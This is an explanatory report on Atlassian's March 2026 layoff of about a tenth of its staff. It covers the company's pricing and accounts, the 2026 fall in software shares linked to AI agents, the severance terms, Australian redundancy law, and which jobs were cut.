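# Atlassian's March 2026 layoff of about 10% of its staff and the part AI played in it

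## Atlassian, its staff and its accounts before the layoff

Atlassian sells software that teams use to plan, track and write up their work. Mike Cannon-Brookes and Scott Farquhar founded it in Sydney in 2002. Its shares trade on the Nasdaq, and its parent company is an American corporation with executive offices in San Francisco. On 11 March 2026 Cannon-Brookes, by then the only chief executive, told staff that he was cutting about 1,600 jobs, roughly a tenth of the company. In his memo (Atlassian, 2026), he said the cuts would pay for "further investment in AI and enterprise sales" and strengthen the company's finances. He denied that AI was simply replacing people but conceded that it changed how many people some areas needed. How much AI had to do with the layoff is disputed, and much of the dispute depends on facts that predate March 2026, starting with what Atlassian's customers pay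 for.

### Products and pricing

The founders built the company on Jira, which software teams use to list bugs and planned features as separate items and track each one until it is finished. Confluence holds a team's shared documents. Trello is a simpler planning tool for individuals, and Loom records short videos that colleagues can watch when it suits them. Jira Service Management handles requests to IT and HR departments. Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant and family of AI agents, works across these products. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps.

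According to Atlassian's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), Jira, Confluence and Jira Service Management brought in most of the company's revenue. Atlassian then had more than 300,000 customers, including small firms and over 80% of the Fortune 500. About half the users of its core products worked in business departments such as marketing or finance.

Most of these customers first signed up without dealing with a salesperson. They tried a free version and paid on the website, and the software then spread from one team to the next. In recent years Atlassian has added a sales force to win more business from its largest customers. In the same annual report, it warned investors that it might have to reduce other spending, such as research and development, to pay for more selling. Companies routinely warn investors about things that may never happen, so this is weak evidence that Atlassian was already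 planning such cuts. Still, the trade-off it described in August 2025 was much the same as the one Cannon-Brookes announced the following March.

Atlassian mostly uses seat-based pricing, charging customers for each person who uses its software. If a firm with 1,000 people on Jira lets 100 of them go, it needs only 900 seats when its subscription renews. Most customers are on monthly or annual terms, so the loss can reach Atlassian quickly. Atlassian can make up for lost seats by raising prices, selling the same people more products or reaching new departments, but what it earns from each of these still depends on how many people its customers employ.

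AI may therefore reduce both the number of people Atlassian needs to build and support its software and the number of people its customers need, and with them the seats those customers buy. Atlassian cautiously acknowledged the risk to its market, writing that AI might change how software and business teams work. No damage had shown up in sales by the end of 2025. Atlassian's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), which covers the last three months of that year, lists growth in paid seats first among the reasons for higher revenue.

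Atlassian includes Rovo in subscriptions to its main products, so a customer who starts using it does not necessarily pay more, while Atlassian bears the cost of developing and running it. The company expected its AI spending to hold down profit margins in the near term. The return would have to come indirectly, from customers who stay, add users or move to more expensive plans.

### How to read the accounts

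Atlassian's fiscal year ends on 30 June. FY25, for example, is the year that ended on 30 June 2025, when revenue was $5.2 billion. The layoff came in the third quarter of FY26.

The company publishes two versions of its profit. GAAP figures follow US accounting rules, while non-GAAP figures leave out certain costs that management thinks obscure how the business is running. For FY25, Atlassian (2025) reported a GAAP operating loss of $130.4 million and a non-GAAP operating profit of $1,287.3 million. Its operating margin, which is operating profit or loss as a percentage of revenue, was -3% under GAAP and 25% on a non-GAAP basis.

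Stock-based compensation, or pay in the form of shares, made up about $1.36 billion of that $1.42 billion difference in FY25. The remaining $56 million or so was amortisation, the gradual writing-off of technology and other assets that came with companies Atlassian had bought. Most employees receive part of their pay as restricted stock units, which turn into shares over time if they stay. Atlassian pays out no cash when the units become shares, which is one reason it could make a GAAP loss in FY25 and still generate $1.4 billion in free cash flow, the cash left from operations after spending on property and equipment. The new shares leave other shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

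Stock-based compensation equalled 26% of revenue, and more than two-thirds of it went to research and development, where over half the staff worked. When an engineer leaves, the non-GAAP accounts show the saving in salary and benefits, while the GAAP accounts also include the saving in shares. To report a GAAP profit, a company in Atlassian's position must either grow revenue faster than its share awards or pay fewer people in shares. Atlassian's *Q3 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) lists a faster route to GAAP profit among the aims of the March restructuring.

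A restructuring charge is the one-off cost that a company books for a reorganisation, here mostly severance pay and the cost of leaving office space. Atlassian's FY25 definition of non-GAAP profit excluded stock-based compensation and amortisation. In its results for the quarter to September 2025, Atlassian (2025) had added restructuring charges to these exclusions. Severance therefore does not reduce non-GAAP profit, but the wages saved afterwards increase it.

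Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are revenue that customers have contracted for but Atlassian has not yet recognised. They stood at $3.8 billion at the end of December 2025, up 44% in a year, and the company expected to recognise about 71% of that within twelve months. Atlassian presented the increase as a sign of commitment from large customers. Some of it probably reflects longer contracts, since the part due within a year grew by only 30%. Even that growth is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers were already leaving.

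### How many people worked there

Atlassian had 13,813 full-time employees on 30 June 2025. By the end of December its headcount was 14,626. It added 537 people from October to December, which it attributed mainly to hiring in sales and in research and development, including staff from its acquisitions of DX, which measures how productive software developers are, and The Browser Company of New York, which makes web browsers.

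Cannon-Brookes's "~10% (or ~1,600 employees)" implies an even larger total of about 16,000. Some reports of the layoff compare the 1,600 with the June figure instead, which makes the cut look larger than the roughly 10% the company stated.

| Date | Staff | 1,600 jobs as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 13,813 | 11.6% |
| 30 September 2025 | 14,089 | 11.4% |
| 31 December 2025 | 14,626 | 10.9% |
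| March 2026, implied by the memo | about 16,000 | 10% |

Hiring and acquisitions account for the rise to 14,626 in December. The other 1,400 or so people in the figure of 16,000 are unexplained. The counting method may explain some of the gap, because the June figure covers only full-time employees and Atlassian also uses temporary staff and consultants, but that is a guess. Rounding is a simpler possible explanation. A cut of 1,550 people, or 10.5% of staff, would also round to "about 1,600" and "about 10%", but would imply a total of about 14,800, fewer than 200 above the December count. The figure of 16,000 is best treated as the result of dividing one rounded number by another. The counts do show that Atlassian was still growing a few months before the layoff and was already hiring in sales, one of the areas it meant to fund with the savings.

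### The cuts of 2023 and 2025

The March 2026 layoff was at least the third round of job cuts in three years. In March 2023 Atlassian announced that it would lay off around 500 people, or 5% of its staff. Cannon-Brookes and Farquhar, who then ran the company together, wrote that they were "rebalancing" the skills it needed. They had reorganised the company a month earlier in response to a difficult economy, but decided that this did not go far enough. Recruitment, programme management and an internal research group were among the teams that lost the most people. The founders said the cuts did not reflect the company's financial performance, because they would spend the money on other roles. They expected growth from moving customers to the cloud, IT service software and large customers, and did not mention AI.

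Later headcounts broadly support the claim about reinvestment. If 500 people were 5% of the staff, Atlassian employed about 10,000 at the time, and it had 13,813 by June 2025. The cut changed the mix of jobs but did not leave the company smaller for long. Atlassian had therefore already argued, three years before the 2026 layoff, that some jobs must go to pay for others, though AI was not yet one of the things it wanted to pay for.

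The next cut was much smaller but caused a more direct dispute about AI. On 30 July 2025 Cannon-Brookes told staff in a pre-recorded video that jobs would be cut and that they would have to wait fifteen minutes for an email about their own. Atlassian said 150people would leave, in the United States, Australia, India, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom, according to Cyber Daily's *Atlassian says Australian employees axed in mass redundancies* (2025). That was about 1% of the workforce. ITPro's *Atlassian denies AI is behind customer service job cuts* reported that the jobs were in customer service and support, but compared the cuts with an out-of-date total of 12,000 staff.

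Atlassian said its products had improved, so customers needed less help and the support team had more people than it had work for. Some of the press attributed the cuts to AI instead. *Tech billionaire Mike Cannon-Brookes tells workers they have been replaced with AI* (Micallef, 2025) reported that AI would take over most of the 150 jobs. The timing encouraged that reading, since Farquhar had given a speech only hours earlier urging Australia to embrace AI. A company spokesperson told Cyber Daily, "These roles are not being replaced by AI."

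The spokesperson also said that support work had fallen mainly because customers needed less help, but that AI built into Atlassian's contact form now let them solve some problems themselves. The company therefore described AI as a secondary cause of the fall while denying that it had replaced anyone. Both claims can be true only if "replaced" means that an AI system takes over a particular person's job. If it means that AI handles enquiries that would otherwise have gone to a person, then some replacement took place by Atlassian's own account. The statement included no figures on how many enquiries the contact form had handled, so there is no way to check which cause was larger.

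In the quarter to September 2025, Atlassian booked a restructuring charge of $55.7 million for the reorganisation, which took four percentage points off its GAAP operating margin. Just over half of the charge came from the job cuts, with $27.9 million for severance and similar payments and $1.4 million for departing staff's stock-based compensation. The other $26.4 million came from office space, after Atlassian moved out of several floors of a leased building and wrote down their value.

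Almost all the severance falls under cost of revenue, which includes customer support, and none under research and development or sales. This matches the reports about who lost their jobs. The number of people is less certain. A charge of $27.9 million for 150 employees is about $186,000 each, which seems high for support staff in six countries, and it may include departures beyond those announced in July. Total headcount still rose by nearly 300 in the same quarter.

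### Who controls the company

Atlassian's ordinary investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. Entities connected with Cannon-Brookes and Farquhar own substantially all the Class B shares. At the end of June 2025 there were 165.9 million Class A shares and 97.0 million Class B shares. The Class B shares made up about 37% of all shares and, by Atlassian's calculation, carried about 85% of the votes. Class B holders keep a majority of the votes as long as their shares are at least a tenth of the total.

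PortfolioSavvy (2026), a website that reproduces regulatory filings, gives a lower figure for Cannon-Brookes's holding, 22% of Class A stock at the end of 2025. The figure is probably lower because such filings count one holder's Class B shares as if he had converted them into Class A, but leave everyone else's unconverted. The percentage is a poor measure of his voting power. If he and Farquhar own similar amounts, each has more than 40% of the votes.

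Farquhar stepped down as joint chief executive at the end of August 2024 and stayed on as a director and special adviser. When Atlassian announced layoffs in 2023, the founders wrote that "the final call is on us as co-founders", but in 2026 Cannon-Brookes wrote that he had made the decision himself. No outside shareholder could have outvoted the two founders, so the layoff cannot be attributed to an investor revolt. Investors could still put pressure on the company through its share price, which had been falling, because Atlassian paid much of its staff in shares.

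## The share price and the business in March 2026

Atlassian's shares closed at about $75 on 11 March 2026, the day Cannon-Brookes announced the layoff. They had fallen 53% since the start of the year, according to iTiger's *Atlassian to Cut About 10% of Workforce*. They had also lost about a third of their value in 2025, and The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO* (2026) put the total fall from their 2021 peak at more than 84%. Yet on 5 February the company had reported its fastest revenue growth in at least six quarters. At $75 a share, Atlassian was worth about $20 billion, a little over three times the revenue it expected for the year.

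### The February results and forecast

Atlassian (2026) reported revenue of $1,586 million for the three months to December 2025, up 23% on a year earlier. Revenue from its cloud products, which Atlassian hosts for customers to use over the internet, rose 26% to $1,067 million, passing $1 billion in a quarter for the first time. Contracted revenue (RPO) rose 44% to $3,814 million.

Some of the cloud growth came from customers who were already paying for Data Center, the version of Atlassian's software that customers run on their own servers. The company is retiring Data Center, and many of these customers are moving to the cloud. Chief financial officer Joe Binz told analysts that these moves added a "mid-to-high single-digit" amount to the cloud growth rate. The purchase of DX added about three-quarters of a percentage point. That leaves perhaps 16 to 20 points for extra seats, higher prices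 and additional products, which is still fast growth for a company of this size.

Data Center revenue also rose, by 20%, but mostly for temporary reasons. Customers were paying higher prices, and the plan to retire the product had changed the accounting, so Atlassian recognised more of the revenue from each new subscription at the start. Atlassian warned in its shareholder letter that Data Center growth would slow considerably in FY27.

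For the March quarter, Atlassian forecast cloud growth of about 23%, down from 26%. Its forecast of 24.3% for the whole of FY26 implies growth of between 22% and 23% in the June quarter. Atlassian had been forecasting cautiously all year, though investors worried about AI could read the slowdown as the first sign of damage. Capital Brief reported that in August 2025 the company expected cloud revenue to grow by only 21% in FY26. The February forecast of 24.3% was therefore a substantial increase, and DX accounted for only about one point of it. The company also wrote that its forecast allowed for weaker seat growth and customer retention.

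The shares fell despite the good results. SiliconANGLE's *Atlassian shares slide as cloud growth outlook tempers strong earnings beat* (2026) reported a drop of nearly 4% in late trading and attributed it to the cloud forecast, while Michael West Media's *Tech giant’s shares slide after ‘software-mageddon’* gave a figure of 6.3%. On the earnings call, Gregg Moskowitz of the bank Mizuho noted that the shares had already lost almost 40% in five weeks with "no company-specific news" (S&P Global Market Intelligence, *Atlassian Corporation FQ2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). They were then at about $98, and by 11 March they had lost nearly another quarter of their value.

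### The fall in software shares

Moskowitz's remark points to a cause outside Atlassian. In mid-January Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, released an early version of Claude Cowork, an agent that does for general office work what its Claude Code does for programming. In the first week of February it added plug-ins for particular industries. Zahn (2026) reported in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* that some investors saw the tool as a possible replacement for widely used business software. The S&P 500 software and services index fell about 8% in a week and lost around $1 trillion in value from 28 January, according to Information Age. Traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after SaaS (software as a service), the industry's name for software that customers rent over the internet.

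Atlassian was among the companies that fell furthest.

| Company or index | Fall since the start of 2026 | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | almost 40% | 5 February | S&P Global Market Intelligence |
| Figma | 40% | February | SaaStr |
| HubSpot | 39% | February | SaaStr |
| Salesforce | 28% | February | WTOP |
| Adobe | 23% | February | WTOP |
| S&P Software & Services Select Industry Index | 21% | February | WTOP |
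| SaaStr index of 25 software companies | about 24% | March | SaaStr |
| Atlassian | 53% | 11 March | iTiger |

The figures for Salesforce, Adobe and the S&P index come from WTOP's *Software Stocks Wilted After Claude Cowork’s Debut* (2026). Those for HubSpot (marketing software) and Figma (design software) come from SaaStr, a publication for software founders. By March, Atlassian's share price had fallen further than that of any other company in the 25-company index that SaaStr (2026) tracks.

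Nothing Atlassian's managers did that winter can explain a fall across the whole industry, but Atlassian's shares fell about twice as far as the average. One likely reason for the larger fall is that Atlassian built its business selling to software teams, and AI agents had advanced furthest at writing software. Its GAAP losses may be another, since investors had less current profit to fall back on if growth disappointed.

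### The argument against seat-based pricing

The investors argue that if an AI agent can do part of a software team's work, Atlassian's customers can finish the same projects with fewer people. They may lay some off or leave jobs empty when people resign. Atlassian then loses seats at the next renewal, even if as many tasks pass through Jira as before. Damien Klassen, head of investments at the Australian firm Nucleus Wealth, made this case to Richardson (2026), in *Atlassian to cut 1600 jobs*. If clients need far fewer than 1,000 people on a project, he said, Atlassian's products are "just less valuable", because their main benefit is communication within software teams.

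A company that loses seats can try to charge more for each one that remains. The second half of the argument is that AI makes this harder, because it also lowers the cost of writing software. A start-up can build a rival to Jira with fewer engineers, and a large customer can build a tool for its own use. The technology analyst Lian Jye Su, quoted by Cyber Daily, said investors saw Cowork both as a way to build such custom tools and as a threat to companies whose software depends on people using it. The two effects reinforce each other, because a customer with fewer staff needs a less elaborate system to coordinate them, so a simpler replacement may be good enough.

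The shares could fall in 2026 even if none of this happened that year. In the simplest valuation formula, a company is worth next year's cash flow divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth they expect to last. If investors require 10% a year and expect lasting growth of 6%, they will pay 25 times next year's cash flow. If they lower their growth expectation to 2%, they will pay 12.5 times, so the price halves even though next year's cash flow is the same. Real valuations are more complicated, but the formula shows how a share price can collapse despite a strong quarter. The price is therefore evidence of what investors feared, but only weak evidence of how many seats customers had cancelled.

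### Atlassian's reply

Cannon-Brookes answered on 5 February that customers were doing the opposite of what investors feared. Paid seats had grown more than the company expected, and Binz said the growth rate had been stable for four to six quarters, among technical and business users and among large and small customers. This is good evidence that AI had not yet reduced Atlassian's sales. The February letter and call contradict MarketMinute (2026), which later wrote that Atlassian had reported its first systemic decline in enterprise seats in early 2026.

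Total seats can grow even while some departments cut theirs, though, if new departments are joining. On the call, Keith Bachman of BMO asked whether customers of Jira Service Management were using fewer seats for the same work. Cannon-Brookes said the product was growing on that basis too, but conceded that "we're certainly seeing efficiencies coming in some of those customers". He then described growth in HR and finance departments and gave no figures for the like-for-like comparison. Some of the seat growth also came from the way Atlassian packages its products, which can add seats without the customer employing anyone new. Customers of the Teamwork Collection, a bundle of Jira, Confluence, Loom and Rovo, had at least 10% more seats than when they bought the products separately. Cannon-Brookes said this was partly because the bundle gives each user a seat in every product.

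The company's most direct evidence on AI was a comparison between customers. Those whose programmers used AI coding tools created 5% more tasks in Jira than those whose programmers did not, had 5% more monthly users and added seats 5% faster. Cannon-Brookes explained that the last figure compared two growth rates, which most naturally means that if other customers added 10% more seats in a year, the AI users added only about 10.5%. He also said that companies using these tools tend to be growing anyway, which could explain the difference even if AI had no effect.

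Koji Ikeda of Bank of America asked how a 5% increase in Jira use fitted with reports of programmers becoming 30% more efficient. Cannon-Brookes replied that writing code takes up only 20% to 30% of a developer's job, and that more software means more to maintain, secure and manage. That could plausibly mean more tasks in Jira, but Atlassian charges mainly by the number of people, and a team of eight with twice as many tasks still needs only eight seats. To profit from the extra work, Atlassian would have to charge more per person or charge by usage. It already sold some services by usage, including extra AI credits, but Cannon-Brookes said customers preferred paying by seat because it was predictable.

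Atlassian cited its contracted revenue as evidence of future demand. Large customers were signing three-year agreements, and Cannon-Brookes said they were choosing their software for 2027 to 2029. Companies that expected to replace Jira within a year would be unlikely to sign such agreements. But the $2.7 billion of contracted revenue due within twelve months was less than half of a year's revenue at the December rate, so most of the next year's sales still depended on renewals and new orders. Customers with three-year contracts could also still cut seats when those contracts ended.

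Another measure, net revenue retention, compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier, including any that have since cancelled. For Atlassian's cloud products it was above 120% and had risen for three quarters in a row. It is harder to dismiss than total revenue because new customers don't count towards it, but it can still rise if existing customers pay higher prices for fewer seats.

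Rovo had more than five million monthly users, up from 3.5 million a quarter earlier, which shows that many people were willing to try AI inside Atlassian's products. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the software, rose two percentage points over the year, so the cost of running Rovo was not yet reducing profits. Because Atlassian includes Rovo in its main subscriptions, the number of users is weak evidence of revenue. The million seats that customers had bought in the Teamwork Collection are better evidence, since Atlassian calls the bundle its main way of earning money from AI, but it did not say how much more those customers were paying.

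Cannon-Brookes called Anthropic, the maker of Cowork, a partner. He said that Cowork and similar agents could connect to Atlassian's systems and use the records there, and that people would still have to approve work and take part in it. This is a reasonable argument for companies to keep recording their work in Jira, but it doesn't show how many employees would need their own seats if they mostly used Jira through another company's agent.

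Others thought the sell-off was illogical. According to the blogger Dubach, Bank of America pointed out that investors were also selling shares in the large data-centre owners for fear that AI would earn poor returns. If AI was good enough to replace business software, the bank argued, it should earn excellent returns. But both fears could prove right. Competition between AI companies could push their prices so low that customers kept most of the benefit, leaving data-centre owners with poor returns and software companies with fewer seats sold. Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) quoted an analyst with a narrower objection, that security worries would probably keep large companies from using such tools. This objection was more about how soon the threat would arrive than whether it existed.

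### Annual losses and pay in shares

According to The Next Web, Atlassian had been unprofitable since 2017, so it had no record of profits to reassure investors. AP (2023) reported a net loss of $486.8 million for FY23, and Atlassian reported smaller losses for the next two years.

| Period | Revenue | GAAP net loss | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY23 | $3.5 billion | $486.8 million | 14% |
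| FY24 | $4.4 billion | $300.5 million | 7% |
| FY25 | $5.2 billion | $256.7 million | 5% |
| July to December 2025 | $3.0 billion | $94.5 million | 3% |

The trend in net loss looks better than the underlying business did. The operating loss, which excludes tax, interest and gains or losses on investments, grew from $117.1 million in FY24 to $130.4 million in FY25 and stayed at 3% of revenue.

Stock-based compensation accounts for Atlassian's operating losses. In the December quarter it cost $453 million, or 29% of revenue, while the operating loss was $48 million. Without it, Atlassian would have made an operating profit of about $405 million, and cutting it by 11% would have been enough to break even. The company already expected to break even in the March quarter, helped by many Data Center renewals, but it still forecast an operating margin of -3% for the full year. This may be why the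 March memo described the goal as "sustained" GAAP profitability.

A falling share price makes this kind of pay more expensive for the other shareholders. Companies usually set an award's value in dollars and then work out the number of shares. At $160 a share, a $100,000 award takes 625 shares, and at $75 it takes 1,333. Atlassian's stock-based compensation in FY25 was about $1.36 billion. Awards worth that much would take 8.5 million shares at the higher price, or about 3% of the company's shares, and 18 million at the lower price, or about 7%. These are rough figures, since awards turn into shares over several years and some employees leave before theirs do. Atlassian can offset the dilution by buying back shares, but then it spends cash on what was supposed to be a non-cash cost.

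The fall also affects awards that employees already hold. Someone who received 1,000 units at $160 had expected shares worth $160,000 and now expects $75,000. Under GAAP, Atlassian generally keeps recording the cost at the share price on the day it made the award, so its total expense for those units is still $160,000. If it grants more shares to stop people leaving, it adds a new cost to the old one. With fewer employees, Atlassian makes fewer new awards and has fewer old ones to supplement.

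The investment bank William Blair wrote in a note that investors had been asking for higher profits from a company of Atlassian's size, according to CRN's *Atlassian Plans 1,600 Layoffs With Savings Shift To AI, Enterprise Sales*. Cannon-Brookes seemed to agree. In the memo of 11 March, he wrote that the bar for a "great" software company had gone up, and he named profitability as well as growth. Atlassian reaffirmed its revenue forecasts the same day, so a sudden loss of business since February is unlikely to have caused the layoff.

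## How the layoff was announced and carried out

Cannon-Brookes announced the layoff in a memo and a video on the afternoon of Wednesday, 11 March, San Francisco time (Thursday morning in Sydney). According to CRN, he recorded the video with Atlassian's own Loom software. The company put the memo on its website and attached it to its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the American stock market regulator, so investors and journalists learned of the cuts on the same day as the staff.

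In the video he called it "a very tough day" and apologised for the disruption to people's lives. Employees were then due to get an email within 20 minutes telling them whether they were losing their jobs or whether Atlassian was "starting consultation" in their region. He had used much the same method in July 2025.

The announcement was timed better for employees in Australia than for those in most other places. The news was out by 8:45 a.m. in Sydney, the time of the share price quoted in Brandon How's *Atlassian to cut 1,600 jobs amid AI push*. It was then 3:15 a.m. in India and late evening in Germany, so many employees there probably found the announcement and their own email together when they woke up. Employees in Sydney were awake as they waited for their emails, a wait that Capital Brief's *‘Morale is in the toilet’* described as "agonising". One engineer wrote on LinkedIn that 16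 years at the company had ended "not with a big goodbye and a party, but a morning email".

Atlassian left Slack, its internal chat system, open on departing employees' phones for 6 to 12 hours, depending on their time zone, so they could say goodbye. It restricted access to Confluence, saying this was to protect customers' data. The company had been less strict in 2023, when it wrote that blocking communication tools immediately was the industry standard but "didn't feel right to us" (Atlassian, 2023). Most departing employees could then stay in touch with their teams until the end of the week. Even those with access to sensitive data, whose laptops Atlassian locked, could still use Confluence and Slack on other devices.

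### Where jobs ended at once and where Atlassian had to consult

In at least two American states, Atlassian's layoffs took effect two days after the company gave notice. California EDD's *WARN report* (2026), the state employment department's list of layoff notices, dates the notice 11 March and lists the layoffs as effective on 13 March. LayoffTracker (2026), a website that copies such notices, gives the same dates for Washington state.

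The notices are named after the federal WARN Act, which entitles employees to 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or pay in lieu of notice, according to Legal Aid at Work's *The W.A.R.N. Act*. In 2023 Atlassian kept people employed for the notice period. LayoffTracker's *Atlassian US Inc* lists a California notice dated 6 March that year and an end date of 5 May, 60 days later. Oracle did much the same in 2026, giving notice in California on 1 April for jobs that ended on 1 June. Atlassian most likely paid people instead of giving notice in 2026, since it included "notice period" payments in its estimate of the layoff's cost.

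Employees who stay on the payroll for another 60 days normally keep receiving shares as they fall due, while those who leave after two days usually lose any shares they have not yet earned. The memo did not mention unearned shares.

Elsewhere, the company had to consult employees or their representatives before cutting their jobs. It told investors that the cuts in each country were subject to local law and that it expected to finish most of them, including cash payments, by the end of June. It did not list the countries where it was consulting.

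The rules matter most in Australia, where Atlassian made about 30% of the cuts. *Redundancy*, a guide from the Fair Work Ombudsman, the country's workplace regulator, defines a redundancy as when a business no longer needs anyone to do an employee's job. New technology is an accepted cause, and the guide gives the example of a job that a machine can do. Atlassian therefore had no reason under this definition to deny that AI was replacing people, but it had reason to be careful about hiring, because a dismissal is not a genuine redundancy if the employer brings in someone else to do the same job. For example, Atlassian could cut an engineer and hire a salesperson, but it could not safely hire another engineer to do the same work.

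An employee cannot claim unfair dismissal if the redundancy is genuine. For it to be genuine, the employer must also consider whether it could reasonably give the person another job in the business, and must follow any consultation rules in the award or workplace agreement that covers them. An award sets legally binding minimum conditions for an industry or occupation.

Under these rules, consultation starts after the employer has made a "definite decision" on a major change, according to Mondaq's *The importance of getting redundancies right*. Atlassian could therefore lawfully decide to cut a tenth of its staff before discussing it with any of them. It then had to tell the people who might lose their jobs what it was planning, discuss ways of limiting the harm and consider their suggestions.

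An employer cutting 15 or more jobs must also write to Centrelink, the government's welfare agency, before the dismissals, giving the reasons, the timing, and the number and types of jobs. It must also notify and consult a union if it could reasonably be expected to know that some of the affected employees are members, according to My Business.

How much of this protected Atlassian's staff depends partly on which of them an award covered. Coverage can decide a case, as in *Leesa Zaicos v Tamworth Dementia Respite Service Inc* (2025), where the Fair Work Commission, the workplace tribunal, ruled on appeal that an award applied to a dismissed employee and that her employer had not consulted as the award required. Atlassian did not disclose how many of its Australian employees an award or agreement covers.

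Employers can also consult workers too late. Information Age's *Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (2026) describes how LVL80, a Sydney crane company, made a contracts administrator redundant partly because AI could do some of his work. The company met with him once, for at most 30 minutes, and dismissed him on the day it turned him down for a vacant job. The tribunal accepted that employers commonly divide a redundant worker's duties among colleagues, but it awarded him almost A$18,000 because LVL80 had in effect decided before consulting him and could have moved him to the vacant job.

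There is no evidence that Atlassian made the same mistake. Richardson reported that affected Australians received their emails shortly after the video and would be out of work "within weeks", which left some time for consultation. But Atlassian did not say how long it consulted people or whether anyone kept a job as a result.

### How Atlassian chose who would go

Cannon-Brookes described the selection of staff to lay off as "incredibly thorough" but explained it in one sentence of the memo. He wrote that the company had followed "company-wide principles and a disparate impact analysis" and made some structural changes. It had also tried to keep people with the skills to help it thrive as an "AI-first company", including strong performers, graduates and people with transferable skills.

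A disparate impact analysis is a statistical check on whether an apparently neutral way of choosing people harms one group, such as women, an ethnic minority or older workers, much more than others. The term comes from American discrimination law. An employer draws up a provisional list of cuts and compares the rates for each group. Suppose a division of 1,000 people, 400 of them over 40, must cut 100 jobs. If age made no difference, about 40 of those leaving would be over 40. If the list has 60, the division is cutting 15% of its older staff and under 7% of its younger staff, a gap that would almost never arise by chance. The employer then needs either a good business reason for its criteria or a different list.

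Atlassian had particular reason to check how the cuts affected different age groups. Graduates, presumably meaning people hired recently from university, are mostly young, so a preference for keeping them tends to shift cuts towards older colleagues. The company did not disclose which groups it compared, what it found or whether it then changed who would be laid off.

Atlassian also did not publish the principles, or say who applied them or how much performance ratings counted. The largest gap is how many jobs were lost to structural changes and how many to individual choices. Closing a team can remove excellent people along with weak ones, while shrinking a team requires choosing among its members. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the 1,600 left because Atlassian no longer wanted their work and how many because it rated their skills below their colleagues'. The stated preference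 is clearer evidence that AI changed whom Atlassian wanted to employ than that AI had taken over the work of those who left.

Many employees read the sentence as a judgment of their work. Capital Brief's *‘I’m in absolute shock’* reported that for many, the news itself hurt less than the suggestion that performance had played a part. It concluded that if Atlassian had kept its strong performers, those who left were not among them. That does not strictly follow, since Atlassian did not promise in the memo to keep every strong performer, and anyone could lose their job to structural changes. But the inference was easy to make, and future employers could make it too.

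### The severance terms

Atlassian offered laid-off staff at least 16 weeks' pay, plus a week for each year of service. It also paid their annual bonus early, prorated for the part of the fiscal year they had worked, and gave US$1,000 to those who returned their laptops. Eligible employees and their families kept their healthcare plans for six months. The company promised to pay out parental leave that staff had already booked, and offered counselling, help with finding another job and support for people on work visas. In some countries the terms still depended on consultation with employee representatives.

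An Australian who has just passed five years at Atlassian and earns a base salary of A$156,000, or A$3,000 a week, would receive 16 weeks' pay plus another five, for a total of A$63,000. If they left in mid-March, they would also receive about 70% of a full year's bonus. The laptop payment would add about A$1,400.

The legal minimum for the same person is 10 weeks of redundancy pay, or A$30,000, according to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *Redundancy pay*. Notice is separate, and DEWR, the federal employment department, gives the standard minimum as four weeks after more than five years' service, which brings the total to A$42,000. The memo did not specify whether Atlassian's 21 weeks included notice. The employee received A$21,000 more than the law required if they did, or A$33,000 more if Atlassian paid notice separately.

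| Service (just past each anniversary) | Atlassian's package | Legal minimum redundancy pay | Legal minimum including notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 17 weeks | 4 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 3 years | 19 weeks | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 5 years | 21 weeks | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |
| 9 years | 25 weeks | 16 weeks | 20 weeks |
| 10 years | 26 weeks | 12 weeks | 16 weeks |

Cannon-Brookes wrote that the company was "going beyond requirements in every region". The Australian figures support this even if the package included notice, though someone with nine years' service would then have received only about five weeks more than the law requires. New employees gained the most over the legal minimum, because everyone received the 16 weeks, while the law gives no redundancy pay to people with less than a year's service.

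Whether Atlassian counted pay in lieu of notice towards the 16 weeks matters more in the United States. If it did, a new employee entitled to 60 days' notice, or about eight and a half weeks, received only about seven and a half weeks' pay beyond it. Employees may also have had to sign an agreement to receive the money. Briefly's *Tech CEO extremely apologetic as he lays off 252 California workers*, a summary of a report by the news site SFGATE, refers to payments for "workers who sign", and American severance agreements usually require employees to give up the right to sue.

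### The change of chief technology officer

On the same day, Atlassian announced that Rajeev Rajan, its chief technology officer (CTO), would step down on 31 March after almost four years. Rajan had led Meta's engineering hub in the Pacific Northwest and spent more than two decades at Microsoft, according to GeekWire. The company split his job between Taroon Mandhana, who became CTO for Teamwork, and Vikram Rao, who became CTO for Enterprise and remained chief trust officer.

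Atlassian called the two men "next generation AI talent". That description fits Mandhana, who had been head of engineering for AI and products, but it fits Rao less clearly, since a chief trust officer usually deals with security, privacy and compliance. The new titles match the reorganisation in the memo, where Cannon-Brookes said he wanted separate leadership teams for the company's product collections and other sources of revenue.

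Atlassian presented Rajan's departure as part of the restructuring and did not say whether he chose to leave. It may have wanted AI specialists to lead its engineers, or the new structure may have had no place for a single CTO. Richardson reported that Atlassian had recently named James Choung to the vacant chief financial officer post, also starting in March.

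## Which jobs were cut

More than 900 of the roughly 1,600 jobs cut were in software research and development. About 640 of the jobs were in North America, 480 in Australia and 250 in India, according to The Next Web. That leaves about 230 in Japan, the Philippines, Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

These numbers come from Atlassian, and no one outside the company has counted the jobs. Samfiru Tumarkin LLP, a Canadian law firm, attributes the North American figure to a company spokesperson. The Next Web took the R&D figure from another news site, Implicator.ai, but that figure most likely came from the spokesperson too, since only Atlassian knew which department each person worked in.

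### Australia's share

Australians made up a slightly larger share of the cuts than of the staff. Atlassian's *Public Report* for 2024–25, a filing on gender equality in its Australian workforce, lists 3,688 employees, about 27% of the 13,813 people the company employed worldwide in June 2025. But 30% of the cuts were in Australia. A proportionate cut would have eliminated about 430 Australian jobs instead of 480.

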